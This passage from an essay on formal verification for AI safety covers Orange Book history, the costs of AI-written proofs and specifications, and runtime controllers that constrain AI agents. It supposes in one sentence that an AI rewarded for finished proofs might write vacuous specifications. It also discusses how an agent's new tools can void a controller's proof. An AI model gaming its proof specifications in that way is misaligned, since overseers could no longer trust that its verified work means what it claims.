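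Proving narrower properties is more practical, but the proofs cover fewer dangers. In DNA synthesis, for example, Tegmark and Omohundro wanted machines to operate only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a much easier goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If its makers have a list of dangerous sequences, they need only prove that its software rejects them. However, that proof does not cover new pathogens missing from the list, which are a large part of what people fear from AI.

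The Orange Book suffered from a mismatch between the properties it evaluated and those many users needed. That problem therefore carries over most clearly to general-purpose AI. Even A1, the highest rating, covered secrecy and did little for a bank worried about falsified accounts. A proof about a chatbot could similarly cover the properties its developers managed to define but miss the harms its users fear. The problem is much smaller for a firewall or a tank, because the people who need protection can often state the property they want.

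### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

In the early 1980s, a specialist produced perhaps two to six lines of verified code a day. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes that some earlier benchmarks for AI-written verified code used textbook-style tasks averaging 19 lines. At the 1980s rate, a program of that length would have taken a specialist three to ten working days. AI agents now prove contest theorems in a few minutes.

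The change seems to have been fast. In February, *AlgoVeri* (2026) compared languages for writing verified programs and found that AI did best in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, while Lean was still a significant barrier. By October, agents had proved all of VeriContest in Lean. The two benchmarks contain different problems, so the contrast doesn't measure how much the models improved. The agents could also correct their proofs using Lean's feedback, which probably explains part of their success. Memorization is a less likely explanation, because nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, although proofs for another tool were public.

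The VeriContest result comes from a team that sells verification and so has an interest in making proof look cheap. The team says it does not know how far the result will carry over to customers' software, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

The LOCK project's records suggest how much labour AI might save by automating proofs. The project spent 37,581 hours on formal assurance. If AI had written all the lemmas and proofs, done the covert-channel analysis, and proved the code so that nobody had to compare it with the design by hand, about 8,400 hours would have remained, nearly all for the specification. AI would have removed more than three quarters of the formal work, but only about 14 per cent of all the software labour.

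A wrong specification can also make a proof worthless. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The title of *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a paper on AI-written verified code, describes this kind of result well. Rewarding an AI system for finishing proofs could encourage it to write specifications this weak if it were allowed to write its own.

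In large projects, people are already falling behind in checking formal statements. *EconCSLib* (2026) reports that by July an AI-assisted project had translated results from 24 economics and computing papers into 986,391 lines of Lean, an average of about 41,000 lines a paper. The translation was complete for 20 papers and partial for the other four. Lean had checked the proofs, but people had not finished the "expensive" job of confirming that the formal statements meant the same as the originals. In the meantime, the project relied on another AI model to judge the translations. Although this project covers mathematics rather than safety software, anyone who turns a safety requirement into a formal statement faces the same work.

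Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and awkward cases. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) proposes a ten-step workflow that keeps ordinary testing and human review alongside AI-written proofs. Testing might well catch a sorting program that returns an empty list, since a programmer who gave it three numbers and got none back would notice.

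The total cost of verified production software is still high. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a verified component. The grants cover design, engineering and preparation for use as well as proof, so they aren't directly comparable with a dollar a theorem. They do suggest that the expense of high assurance has mostly moved to other parts of the work rather than disappeared. As with LOCK, a government is funding the development, so the projects cannot yet show whether ordinary customers would pay for it.

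### When the network or the tank changes

A proof about a network's weights would lapse with each round of training, much as an Orange Book rating lapsed with each new version of a product. A proof about a controller can last longer. If the controller switches the heater off at 82°C whatever the network outputs, the company can replace the network every week without redoing the proof. A security kernel likewise enforced its rules whatever the programs running on it did.

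The controller's proof becomes invalid if someone changes the tank. For example, a new heater that adds 3°C a minute raises the upper bound on the temperature from 90°C to 82 + 3(3 + 1) = 94°C. Giving an AI agent a new tool can also invalidate a proof. A controller that only limits which files an agent may read doesn't protect against harmful emails once the agent can send them, unless its designers extend the world model and the specification to cover email.

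AI-written proofs should make such changes easier to handle than they were for Orange Book vendors. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of specifications and methods to be spread over many systems, making each new one cheap to verify. Suppose a specification costs £3 million to write and check, and each proof costs £10,000. Ten versions under the same specification would cost £3.1 million in total, but £30.1 million if each needed a new specification. Rapid change is therefore a much smaller problem for verifying a firewall, which does roughly the same job from year to year, than for verifying a general-purpose agent that keeps gaining abilities.

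Customers would also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using, which Ammann lists as an open problem. The owner of a tank can inspect the sensor and the heater, but someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot see which model is answering or whether the verified controller is switched on.
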